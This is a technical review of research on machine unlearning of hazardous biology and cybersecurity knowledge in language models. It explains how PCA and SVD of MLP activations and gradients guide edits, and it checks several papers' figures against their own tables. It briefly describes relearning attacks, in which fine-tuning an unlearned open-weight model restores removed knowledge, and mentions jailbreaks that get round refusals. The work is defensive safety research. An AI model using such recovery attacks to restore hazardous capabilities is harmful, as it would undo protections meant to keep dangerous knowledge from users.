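# Principal component analysis of MLP representations for locating hazardous knowledge in language models

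## Forget sets, MLP layers and principal components

Some of what large language models learn from web text could help a person break into a computer network or work with a dangerous pathogen. Machine unlearning aims to remove such knowledge from a trained model by changing its weights, the numbers set during training, while preserving its other abilities. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for finding the directions in which data varies most, helps researchers decide where to make the change. They collect the vectors that pass through a model as it processes hazardous text, apply PCA to them, and check which of the resulting directions are also active on harmless text.

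Three papers supply most of the evidence. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, blamed the failure of earlier methods on edits to overly general representations, and removed the most common directions from each edit. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked how a model changed along each direction during and after unlearning, then steered the unlearning into low-variance directions. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, compared the directions on hazardous and harmless text and damped the strongest ones before editing the weights. The papers are not independent replications, since two share their first two authors and Xiao and colleagues borrow a loss function and a question filter from Sondej and Yang.

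### Why removal has to last

Unlearning is an alternative to two simpler methods. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusal. Developers can also filter dangerous documents out of the training data and retrain from scratch, but Deeb and Roger (2024) consider this impractical in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* because pretraining datasets are so large. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks.

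The value of unlearning depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can correct a weak edit later and keep an unrestricted version for vetted users such as virologists. A company that publishes the weights can do neither. Anyone can download them and train the model further, and the developer cannot recall or patch the copies. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on related data to see whether the removed knowledge returns. Li and colleagues concede that CUT, their unlearning method, does not prevent relearning in open models. Users can also restore the knowledge unintentionally. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), most of the unlearned versions of a small Llama model recovered their target knowledge after further training on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

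Results like these suggest that the knowledge stayed in the weights. Deeb and Roger use a harmless example to define the difference between hidden and removed knowledge precisely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning truly removes this fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that the same training and unlearning would produce in a world where the founding year was 1949. In their notation, the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ must be zero, where $\theta$ is the trained model, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the answer.

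Nobody can compute that quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take facts that cannot be inferred from one another and divide them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. If the model scores higher on V than one that had never learned either group would after the same training, the extra accuracy must therefore come from information still in the weights. However, low accuracy on V does not prove that the information is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might leave V hidden, and the model would pass the test with all the facts still in its weights.

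### The sets of text

Most of this work draws its hazardous facts from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in the UK government's evaluation library. Another version of the paper has 4,157. The conference version also presents a method called RMU in place of the other version's CUT, and later papers use the name RMU.

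WMDP is a proxy for hazardous knowledge because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Its questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. Li and colleagues have one test of whether a model that fails these questions also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the proxy for biology, but the proxy remains untested for cybersecurity.

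Sondej and colleagues started with WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger's version of the benchmark without skill-based or overlapping questions. They kept the questions with short, self-contained answers, 189 in biology and 298 in cybersecurity. To turn these multiple-choice questions into text for unlearning, they had GPT-4.1 restate each fact in simple sentences and used three sentences per question. They built four sets from this material and ordinary web pages.

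| Set | Contents | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Restatements of every selected fact | 567 | 894 |
| Relearn | The restatements for half of the questions | 282 | 447 |
| Evaluation | The other half, as questions | 95 | 149 |
| Retain | Harmless web documents from the same field | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should still handle normally. The attacker trains the model on the relearn set. The evaluation set then measures how much of the knowledge has come back, using the per-token probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The forget set covers the facts behind the evaluation questions but the relearn set does not, following the same logic as T and V.

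Other papers select and split the data differently. Sondej and Yang's earlier selection has 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. Like Xiao and colleagues, they let the attacker train on 80 per cent of the facts and evaluate on the remaining 20 per cent. Post-attack scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The choice of retain set matters more for PCA. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts in biology and computing, but used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles on all subjects, because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. The resulting models lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also pairs WMDP documents with WikiText. The three main papers instead use web text matched by subject, comparing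 biology with biology and computing with computing. A direction inside the model that signals that a passage is about viruses will look specific to the hazardous text when the comparison is with encyclopedia articles on every subject, but a biology corpus will show that it is common in harmless biology text too.

### What an MLP block computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately and adds its result to that token's running vector, called the residual stream.

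In the Llama models that dominate these experiments, the MLP has three weight matrices. The gate projection and the up projection both take the incoming vector $x$ and turn it into a longer one. A smooth switching function called SiLU shrinks the negative entries of the gate's output towards zero, and the block multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, so that the gate controls how much of each "up" entry passes. The down projection brings the product back to the original length:

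$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 such blocks, and each widens a vector of 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The activation is the vector that enters a weight matrix at one token, so it has 4,096 entries for the gate and up projections and 14,336 for the down projection.

Researchers look for facts in MLP layers because of interpretability work from 2022 and 2023. Meng and colleagues located factual associations in GPT models and edited them through MLP weights. Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as promoting particular concepts in the model's next-word prediction, and Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the recall of facts neuron by neuron. Sondej and Yang rely on the work of Nanda and colleagues when they confine their edits to MLPs. Consistent with this, they found that disrupting the MLP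 outputs directly, rather than the residual stream, which attention also writes to, improved the trade-off between forgetting and collateral damage by 40 per cent.

It remains a working assumption, adopted partly for convenience. Sondej and Yang note that attention modules would be more complicated to treat, and Sondej and colleagues cite simpler implementation as a reason for staying with MLPs. Sondej and colleagues also examined the attention projections of one layer and found a pattern much like the one in the MLPs, so a hazardous fact may well leave traces in both.

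### From tokens to a weight update

Unlearning and relearning both change weight matrices, and the structure of these changes makes PCA useful. A weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $a$ into an output $y = Wa$. Training compares the model's prediction with the text and computes a loss $L$, which is high when the prediction is poor. Backpropagation then computes the output gradient $g = \partial L/\partial y$, a vector that describes how the loss changes with each entry of $y$.

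A small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $y_i$ in proportion to $a_j$, and a change in $y_i$ alters the loss in proportion to $g_i$. The gradient for that weight is therefore $g_i a_j$. Written for the whole matrix, it is the outer product of the two vectors, and for a text of many tokens the contributions add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Two dimensions are enough to see the consequences. Let two tokens of hazardous text have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The first coordinate stands for something all biology text shares, the second for what is particular to the fact. Let the output gradients be $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The weight gradient is

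$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\6 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\6 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest form of unlearning adds a small multiple of this matrix to $W$, which raises the loss on the hazardous text. This edit also shifts the output for a harmless biology token with activation $(3, 0)$ by the same small multiple of $(18, 18)$, although that token had no part in the hazardous fact. The shared coordinate was the largest in the activations, so it received most of the edit.

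Suppose instead that we set the first coordinate of both hazardous activations to zero before forming the products. The sum becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the harmless token's output does not move at all. There is a price. For a given small step size the first matrix raises the hazardous loss by 76 units and the second by only 4, so the cleaner edit needs a step 19 times as long for the same effect. Real activations never separate this neatly, and harmless tokens have some component along nearly every direction.

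Each token contributes a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that token's activation and whose columns are all multiples of its output gradient. An update can therefore change the weights only along directions already present in the activations and output gradients, so locating an edit means examining those directions.

### Principal components and singular values

PCA subtracts the mean from a collection of vectors and finds the direction in which the centred vectors spread out most. The unit vector in that direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many components as dimensions. The variance along a component is the average squared length of the centred vectors' projections onto it, and the component's explained variance is its share of the total variance.

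The points $(9, 8)$, $(7, 10)$, $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 2)$ have mean $(5, 6)$, and subtracting it leaves $(4, 2)$, $(2, 4)$, $(-4, -2)$ and $(-2, -4)$. These lie close to the diagonal on which both coordinates are equal. The variance is 18 along the diagonal and 2 perpendicular to it. The first component, which lies along the diagonal, therefore explains 90 per cent of the variance, and each point's position along it is enough to describe the data fairly well. In a model, the points are token vectors with thousands of entries. The components with the most variance are the leading components, which the papers also call top or dominant. The rest are low-variance components, also called bottom or minor.

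In practice researchers obtain the components by singular value decomposition (SVD). Put the centred vectors into a matrix $\tilde H$ with one row for each of $N$ tokens. SVD factors it as

$$\tilde H = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ The variance along component $k$ is $s_k^2/N$. In the four-point example the singular values are about 8.5 and 2.8, and squaring them and dividing by four gives back 18 and 2. SVD applies to any matrix, including the weight gradient of the previous section, and fast approximate versions compute only the first few hundred components.

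Variance measures spread, which is not directly related to danger. A fact that appears in three of 567 sentences contributes little to the total variance, however harmful it is, while a contrast between common words may contribute a lot. If every hazardous token carried exactly the same signal, subtracting the mean before the analysis would remove that signal.

### Few directions, or the remainder

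A model could store hazardous knowledge in at least two ways. The knowledge might occupy a few directions that appear among the forget set's leading principal components, in which case an unlearning method should target those directions. Or the leading components might represent what the hazardous text shares with all text in its field, such as grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, while the hazardous facts are spread thinly over the many remaining directions. Targeting the leading components would then damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology and remove little of the hazardous knowledge.

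Sondej and Yang provide some evidence for the second picture. They computed the update that would make a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, and compared it with the update for Spain and Madrid. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 84 per cent, where 100 per cent means the same direction, so most of the update concerned the form of the sentence rather than France. But the two sentences are harmless and nearly identical, and the overlap between a hazardous fact and a page of ordinary biology could be much smaller.

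Both pictures can also be partly right, because a direction can be specific to the hazardous text by one measure and shared by another. It may carry several times more variance on the forget set than on the retain set and still be very important on both.

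## How the components are computed from activations and gradients

Researchers compute directions for each weight matrix in three ways. PCA of the activations gives directions on the matrix's input side, and PCA of the output gradients gives directions on its output side. The SVD of the weight gradient summed over a whole text approximates both sets of directions at once and needs less memory.

### PCA of activations

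For one weight matrix, such as the up projection in layer 10, the researcher runs the model over the chosen text and records the activation at every token. With $N$ tokens and activations of length $d$, these form an $N \times d$ matrix $A$. The researcher centres $A$ to get $\tilde A$, then takes the SVD of $\tilde A$, as in the previous section, to get the components. They are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\tfrac{1}{N}\tilde A^{\top}\tilde A$.

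The gate and up projections share an input, so they have the same activation components. The down projection has its own, in 14,336 dimensions. At about 20 tokens each, the 567 biology sentences contain only about 11,000 tokens. Since $N$ centred vectors can vary in at most $N-1$ directions, thousands of the down projection's components are undetermined, and many others are estimated from only a few tokens. Sondej and colleagues compute only the leading 512 components because they consider the low-variance ones poorly estimated.

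Xiao and colleagues analyse the output of the down projection in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Their components therefore describe the MLP's output, while those of Sondej and Yang describe the input to each matrix, so component 5 in one paper has no counterpart in the other.

### PCA of output gradients

For the output side, the researcher stacks the output gradients $g_t$ into a matrix $\Gamma$ with one row per token, then centres and decomposes it as before.

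The components computed from gradients depend on the loss as well as the text. Sondej and Yang use their own unlearning loss, which penalises any remaining alignment between an MLP's outputs and its original outputs. Sondej and colleagues use the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign flips every gradient without changing the components, but using a different loss can change them.

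Tokens also contribute unequally to gradient PCA because, as Sondej and Yang observe, most have output gradients close to zero. The variance therefore comes from the minority of tokens where the loss is sensitive to this matrix's output. In activation PCA, the activation at a comma can weigh as much as the activation at a pathogen's name.

Storage is the main practical difficulty with both kinds of PCA. For one MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations and output gradients of the three matrices amount to 51,200 numbers per token, or about 580 million for the biology forget set. Sondej and Yang needed up to 48 gigabytes of memory for their cached vectors. A researcher can instead keep a running covariance matrix for each set of vectors, whose size stays fixed as the amount of text grows. But each covariance matrix has $d^2$ entries, and a single block's matrices contain 650 million numbers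 in total. Collecting the covariance matrices also requires extra code in the model's forward pass.

### SVD of the weight gradient

The weight gradient avoids most of this cost. In terms of the two matrices above, it is

$$G = \sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top} = \Gamma^{\top} A$$

Training software already computes the weight gradient $G$. It has the same shape as the weight matrix, so the three gradients of a block take up 176 million numbers however long the text is. Sondej and colleagues accumulate $G$ over the forget set and factor it as $G = U S V^{\top}$. They use the right singular vectors (the columns of $V$), which have the length of an activation, in place of the activation components, and the left singular vectors (the columns of $U$) in place of the components of the output gradients.

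To see how good a substitute they are, multiply $G$ by its own transpose:

$$G^{\top}G = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} (g_s \cdot g_t)\; a_s a_t^{\top}$$

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of this matrix. Uncentred PCA of the activations would use $\sum_t a_t a_t^{\top}$ instead. The two methods give the same components if the output gradients all have the same length and are mutually perpendicular. Otherwise, the SVD gives more weight to tokens with large gradients, and pairs of tokens reinforce or cancel each other depending on how their gradients align. The same algebra applies to the left singular vectors, with activations and gradients swapped.

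In the two-token example from the previous section, the activations were $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and their leading direction without centring is exactly the shared coordinate, $(1,0)$. The weight gradient was $\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$, and its first right singular vector is about $(0.99, 0.17)$, which is about 10 degrees away from the activations' leading direction.

Unlike two separate PCAs, the SVD also does not give one list of variances for the activations and another for the output gradients. It pairs each right singular vector with a left one, and each pair has a single singular value.

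### The choices behind a list of components

The three main papers combine these procedures with different settings.

| | Sondej and Yang | Xiao and colleagues | Sondej and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Activations and output gradients | MLP outputs | Weight gradient |
| Text | Forget set | Forget set | Forget set, or retain set in a later variant |
| Mean | Separate component | Separate component | Left in |
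| One basis for | Each weight matrix | Each layer | Each weight matrix |
| Computed | After every epoch | Once, on the original model | Once, before a single update |

Subtracting the mean can reverse the order of the components. In the two-token example, the mean activation is $(3,0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The first principal component is now the second coordinate, which stood for the hazardous fact, because it has all the variance. Removing this component as "shared content" would delete the fact and keep everything that biology texts have in common.

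Sondej and Yang prevent this by listing the direction of the mean first, as a "0th" component, before the components of the centred data. Xiao and colleagues do the same, so when they remove eight components, they remove the mean and seven others. The mean is not necessarily perpendicular to the other components. In the four-point example of the previous section, the mean $(5,6)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the first component, so the list would contain nearly the same direction twice.

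If the mean is instead left in the data, the leading singular vector mixes it with the strongest variation around it. The same happens in the SVD of the weight gradient. Of the treatments that Xiao and colleagues compared, keeping the mean separate led to the smallest recovery after an attack.

The leading components are directions of high variance in harmless text if computed on the retain set, and in hazardous text if computed on the forget set. Harmless text does not necessarily use the forget-set components. Sondej and Yang argue that because each fact is rare, a direction common to hundreds of hazardous sentences is unlikely to be specific to one of them. They warn that this argument fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the harmful feature may itself recur throughout the forget set. Using the forget set is convenient because unlearning already runs the model on it, and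 it gave Sondej and Yang their best results. Sondej and colleagues used it for their main experiments but now recommend the retain set with stronger damping.

Each weight matrix has its own basis, which makes 96 bases for Llama-3.1-8B. The tenth component of one matrix has no connection with the tenth component of the next. When Xiao and colleagues average a measurement over 32 layers, they combine components of equal rank, which may represent quite different content.

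In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion weights for any one token. The components can therefore be computed for each expert separately or for all of them together. Sondej and colleagues stack the experts' matrices and compute one SVD for all of them. If the stacked matrices share their input side, this amounts to summing $G_e^{\top}G_e$ over the experts $e$. An expert that processed little of the text then uses directions found from the other experts, but whatever was specific to its own inputs is lost.

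The components also drift as unlearning changes the weights. Sondej and Yang recompute them after each pass through the forget set, using the first pass only to collect vectors and editing the model from the second pass on. Xiao and colleagues keep the original model's components throughout, because they need fixed axes to measure how far the model moves along each one. Drift does not affect the method of Sondej and colleagues, who accumulate one gradient, decompose it and update the weights once.

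### Eliciting the behaviour first

Sondej and colleagues briefly train the model towards the harmful text before computing the activations, gradients and SVD. They add this step because a model may know how to do something harmful but not do it by default. Its activations and gradients on the forget set, and therefore the components, would then mostly reflect harmless content.

Sondej and colleagues do this with low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves the weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $C$, so that the model computes with $W + BC$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $C$. At rank 8, an adapter for one of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP matrices has about 147,000 trainable numbers, 0.25% as many as the matrix has. Sondej and colleagues fit adapters to all the MLP matrices for one pass over the forget set and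 compute the weight gradient with the adapters switched on. They then discard the adapters and apply the edit only to $W$.

### How far the bases agree

Comparing two lists of components one by one would be misleading. If components 12 and 13 have almost the same variance, a few extra sentences can swap them or rotate them within their common plane, and the plane stays where it was. Researchers therefore compare the subspaces that whole sets of vectors span. Let $V$ and $V'$ each hold $k$ perpendicular unit vectors of length $d$ as columns. The usual measure, as in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025), is

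$$\text{overlap}(V, V') = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V^{\top}V' \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of all $k^2$ squared inner products, divided by $k$. It equals 1 when the two sets span the same subspace and 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular.

Random subspaces have an expected overlap of $k/d$, because a random unit vector has on average that fraction of its squared length in any given $k$-dimensional subspace. For 50 components, this is 1.2 per cent for the gate and up projections and 0.35 per cent for the down projection. An overlap is hard to interpret without this baseline. For example, *Mostly Reading* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained on different documents and reports an overlap of 0.155, only about three times its random baseline.

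On Llama-3.1-8B with the biology data, Sondej and colleagues found that the top 50 directions of the weight gradient overlap 65 per cent with the top 50 from activation PCA. If this is the overlap measure defined above, it is more than 50 times the value expected by chance for the gate and up projections, so the weight gradient clearly recovers much of the same structure. However, 65 per cent could mean that about 33 directions coincide and 17 are unrelated, or that all 50 are tilted by 36 degrees. The figure also covers only 50 of the 512 directions that their unlearning method damps. They found no gain from tracking the covariance explicitly, which suggests that the remaining disagreement does little harm in practice.

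Elicitation changes the basis more than switching from activations to weight gradients does. Sondej and colleagues varied the procedure on two forget sets, the biology facts and sycophantic replies. They compared the leading 50 directions on the activation side and averaged the results over all the MLP matrices.

| Elicitation recipe | Overlap with the unelicited model's basis (biology / sycophancy) | Overlap with the default recipe's basis (biology / sycophancy) |
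|---|---|---|
| Default: rank 8, one epoch | 49% / 51% | – |
| New random seed | 47% / 50% | 90% / 93% |
| Rank 2 | 48% / 49% | 92% / 88% |
| Rank 32 | 47% / 49% | 89% / 91% |
| Learning rate divided by 3 | 48% / 52% | 81% / 83% |
| Two epochs | 46% / 47% | 87% / 88% |
| Four epochs | 44% / 44% | 77% / 78% |
| Learning rate multiplied by 3 | 2% / 5% | 2% / 5% |

The bases from two runs that differ only in their random seed overlap by 90 to 93 per cent, which gives a rough measure of the noise. Changing the rank moves the basis about as little as changing the seed. Under every stable recipe, the basis overlaps by only 44 to 52 per cent with that of the model before elicitation, so most of the change comes from the presence of the adapter and little from its settings. Longer training keeps moving the basis slowly. Training diverged when the learning rate was tripled. The loss on the biology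 text rose to 11.82, from 3.42 without an adapter, and the overlap fell almost to the random value.

A weight matrix therefore has no single correct set of components, because PCA describes a particular set of vectors, which changes with the text, the loss and the state of the model. Some properties are more stable than the individual directions. Xiao and colleagues refitted their PCA on 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the cybersecurity forget set and obtained almost the same explained-variance curve each time. This suggests that the concentration of variance is not an accident of sample size, but the directions may still have differed, since two sets of vectors can have the same variances along different axes.

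Unlearning may not need an exact basis. On the hazardous-knowledge sets, Sondej and colleagues got about the same results with and without elicitation, although elicitation changes roughly half of the leading subspace. Interpreting single components requires more caution. To list the words associated with individual components, they used activation PCA on a smaller Llama model with the adapter off, but their unlearning method damps directions taken from weight gradients with the adapter on. A component that they label with words for outbreaks and infection may therefore correspond to a mixture of several directions in the basis used for editing.

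## How much forget-set and retain-set variance each component carries

The explained variance of a component describes only the text that produced it. To find out whether harmless text varies along the same direction, researchers run the model over the retain set and project those activations onto the forget set's components. Let $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the covariance matrices of the activations on the two sets. The shares of forget and retain variance along component $v_k$ are

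$$f_k = \frac{v_k^{\top}\Sigma_f\,v_k}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_f}, \qquad r_k = \frac{v_k^{\top}\Sigma_r\,v_k}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_r}$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, gives a set's total variance over all directions. Over a complete list of components, each set's shares add up to 100 per cent. If some components hold a larger share of the forget variance than of the retain variance, others must therefore hold a smaller one.

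### Five tiers in layer 10

Sondej and colleagues made this comparison for the MLP activations in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used the restated WMDP biology facts as the forget set and biology web text as the retain set. They sorted the first 400 components by forget variance and grouped them into five tiers. The last row below is not in their table. It is 100 per cent minus the sum of the tiers.

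| Components | Forget: Llama | Forget: Qwen | Retain: Llama | Retain: Qwen | Ratio: Llama | Ratio: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.29% | 24.16% | 4.52% | 6.66% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 11–30 | 9.35% | 10.25% | 3.57% | 3.86% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 31–100 | 13.98% | 14.34% | 6.33% | 6.31% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 101–300 | 17.22% | 16.52% | 9.82% | 9.77% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 300–400 | 5.03% | 4.61% | 3.60% | 3.54% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
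| All others (by subtraction) | 35.13% | 30.12% | 72.16% | 69.86% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The ratio of forget-set to retain-set share of variance is highest for the leading components and falls with each successive tier. This looks like evidence that the leading components are the most specific to hazardous text. Sondej and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the leading components are "retain-shared" and the low-variance ones are forget-specific.

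They reach this conclusion by looking at how much retain variance each component carries. The tiers differ in size, so comparing them requires dividing each tier's share by its number of components. The averages below are calculated from the table above, counting the last tier as 100 components.

| Components | Llama: forget, each | Llama: retain, each | Qwen: forget, each | Qwen: retain, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
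| 1–10 | 1.929% | 0.452% | 2.416% | 0.666% |
| 11–30 | 0.468% | 0.179% | 0.513% | 0.193% |
| 31–100 | 0.200% | 0.090% | 0.205% | 0.090% |
| 101–300 | 0.086% | 0.049% | 0.083% | 0.049% |
| 300–400 | 0.050% | 0.036% | 0.046% | 0.035% |

A component in the first tier carries about 12.6 times as much retain variance as one in the last tier on Llama, and about 19 times as much on Qwen. The leading components matter for ordinary biology text. On Llama, the first ten forget components hold 4.52 per cent of the retain variance, whereas ten directions would hold 0.24 per cent if the variance were spread evenly over all 4,096 input directions.

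Both patterns are therefore real and compatible. Retain variance per component rises steeply from the last tier to the first, but forget variance rises more steeply, by a factor of 38 on Llama. The disagreement is over the meaning of "selective". The leading components are the most selective for the forget set when judged by the ratio of shares, but the most shared when judged by the amount of retain variance. Sondej and Yang had earlier judged by frequency alone, which needs no retain set.

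The first version of *RepSelect* confused the two measures by citing the fall in the ratio from about 4 to about 1.4 as the reason why retain variance is "∼4× more concentrated" in the leading components. A falling ratio means that retain variance is less concentrated there than forget variance is. In the revised version, Sondej and colleagues report the concentration of retain variance as a separate observation, which the table supports. They still describe the leading components on Qwen as "retain-dominated", although the retain share is smaller than the forget share in all five tiers. They also still say that retain variance per component differs by a factor of about 4 between the top and bottom tiers. If the first hundred components count as the top and the last hundred as the bottom, the table gives a factor of about 4 on Llama and 4.8 on Qwen.

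### Which measure matters for an edit

Adding $s\,u\,v_k^{\top}$ to the weight matrix changes the output for an activation $a$ by $s\,(v_k \cdot a)\,u$. Here $u$ is a unit vector in the output space and $s$ is the size of the edit. Across a set of text, the variance of this change is $s^2$ times the set's variance along $v_k$.

For an edit of fixed size $s$, the damage depends only on the retain variance. On Llama, an edit along a typical first-tier component disturbs the outputs on retain text 12.6 times as much as an edit along a typical last-tier component. This is the argument for avoiding the leading components.

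But an unlearning method must also change the model's outputs on forget text. If the size of that change is fixed, $s^2$ must be 38 times as large for the last-tier component, because it has 38 times less forget variance. The edit then disturbs the retain text about three times as much as the first-tier edit does ($38.3 / 12.6 \approx 3.0$). By this calculation, the leading components are the better place to edit, and the ratio of shares is the right measure. The same is true when researchers fix the damage to retain text and maximize the change on forget text, which is closer to what Sondej and colleagues do when they hold every method to the same disruption budget.

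The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a change in output amounts to forgetting. Forget sentences may vary along a leading component because some are about viruses and others about bacteria, or because some begin with a name. Editing along that component would change the model's outputs on these sentences a great deal but could leave the facts recoverable. High variance therefore doesn't show that a component carries the facts themselves. The gradient of the forget loss is a better guide to what an edit would achieve. Sondej and colleagues later derive an update that divides this gradient by the retain variance, and this derivation supports their preferred measure better than the tiered table does.

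The table also compares shares of variance rather than absolute variances, and Sondej and colleagues do not list the total variance of each set. A ratio above 1 therefore does not show that a component is more active on hazardous text. For example, if the retain activations had 1.5 times the total variance of the forget activations, the ratio of 1.4 in Llama's last tier would mean slightly less variance on forget text than on retain text. Ratios can still be compared between tiers, because the totals cancel.

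### Outside the first 400 components

On Llama, about 35 per cent of the forget variance and 72 per cent of the retain variance lie outside the analysed components, compared with 30 and 70 per cent on Qwen. The ratio of forget share to retain share outside these components is about 0.5 on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, whereas it was still above 1 in the last tier.

Sondej and colleagues damp only 512 directions and let the unlearning update through everywhere else. Those directions come from the weight gradient, so the table describes them only approximately. If the next 112 components carry no more retain variance than those in the last tier, the first 512 hold at most 32 per cent of the retain variance on Llama. The update would then act mainly in directions that hold over two thirds of the variation in harmless biology text.

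Sondej and colleagues give a formal argument for low disruption that depends on the share of retain variance in the first $k$ directions. An update with no component in those directions cannot affect any activation that lies entirely within them. They measure the share as $\mathrm{tr}(P_k\Sigma_r P_k)/\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_r$, where $P_k$ projects onto the first $k$ directions, and note that the update leaves nearly all retain variance unaffected when the share is close to 1. In the tiered table, the share at $k = 400$ is 0.28 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen, so the guarantee covers less than a third of the retain variance in this layer.

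An update outside the leading components can still be mild, because each direction there carries little retain variance. On Llama, these 3,696 directions each carry an average of 0.02 per cent of the retain variance, 23 times less than in the first tier. But they carry even less of the forget variance, an average of 0.01 per cent each.

The same subtraction offers one way to test a claim in the first version of the paper, that the low-variance directions together "hold most of the forget-specific signal". The forget-specific part is taken to be the forget share of variance minus the retain share. On Llama, this difference totals 37 percentage points over the first 400 components, and the first ten account for 15 of those points. Outside the 400, the difference is negative. Measured by variance, the forget-specific signal is therefore concentrated near the top of the list of components. The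 claim might hold for some other measure, such as the part of the gradient that concerns the answers.

### The figure of 36.4 per cent

To support the view that leading components are shared, Sondej and colleagues also state that the first 50 forget components hold 36.4 per cent of retain variance on Llama and 30.5 per cent on Qwen. Neither figure matches the tiered table if read as a share of total retain variance. On Llama, the first 30 components hold 8.09 per cent and the first 100 hold 14.42 per cent, so the share for the first 50 must lie between these values.

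The Llama figure fits if the denominator is the variance within the 400 analysed components, which hold 27.84 per cent of the total. If the third tier's variance is spread evenly over its 70 components, the first 50 hold about 9.9 per cent of the total, or 35.6 per cent of 27.84. Variance probably declines within the tier, which would raise that share slightly, so 36.4 per cent is plausible.

The same calculation does not work for Qwen. The first 30 components account for 10.52 of the 30.14 per cent of variance captured by the analysed 400, a share of 34.9 per cent, so the share for the first 50 cannot be as low as 30.5 per cent. An even spread would give about 41 per cent.

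Another possible explanation is that the figures for the first 50 components come from two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The same sentence gives 14.7 per cent for the first ten components on Llama and 10.7 per cent on Qwen, and these values match measurements on those two models. The published table for them stops at ten components, so there is no way to check the figures for 50. Either way, the share of total retain variance in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is about 10 per cent, not 36.4 per cent.

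### Two other models and a third kind of text

The measurements on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B cover both biology and cybersecurity, and they include WikiText as well as the matched retain set. Sondej and colleagues again computed the components on the forget set. The table gives the share of each dataset's activation variance in the first ten components.

| Model | Subject | Layer | Forget | Retain | WikiText |
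|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Biology | 0 | 18.6% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Biology | 9 | 27.7% | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cybersecurity | 0 | 20.0% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cybersecurity | 9 | 27.2% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Biology | 12 | 22.6% | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cybersecurity | 12 | 21.0% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

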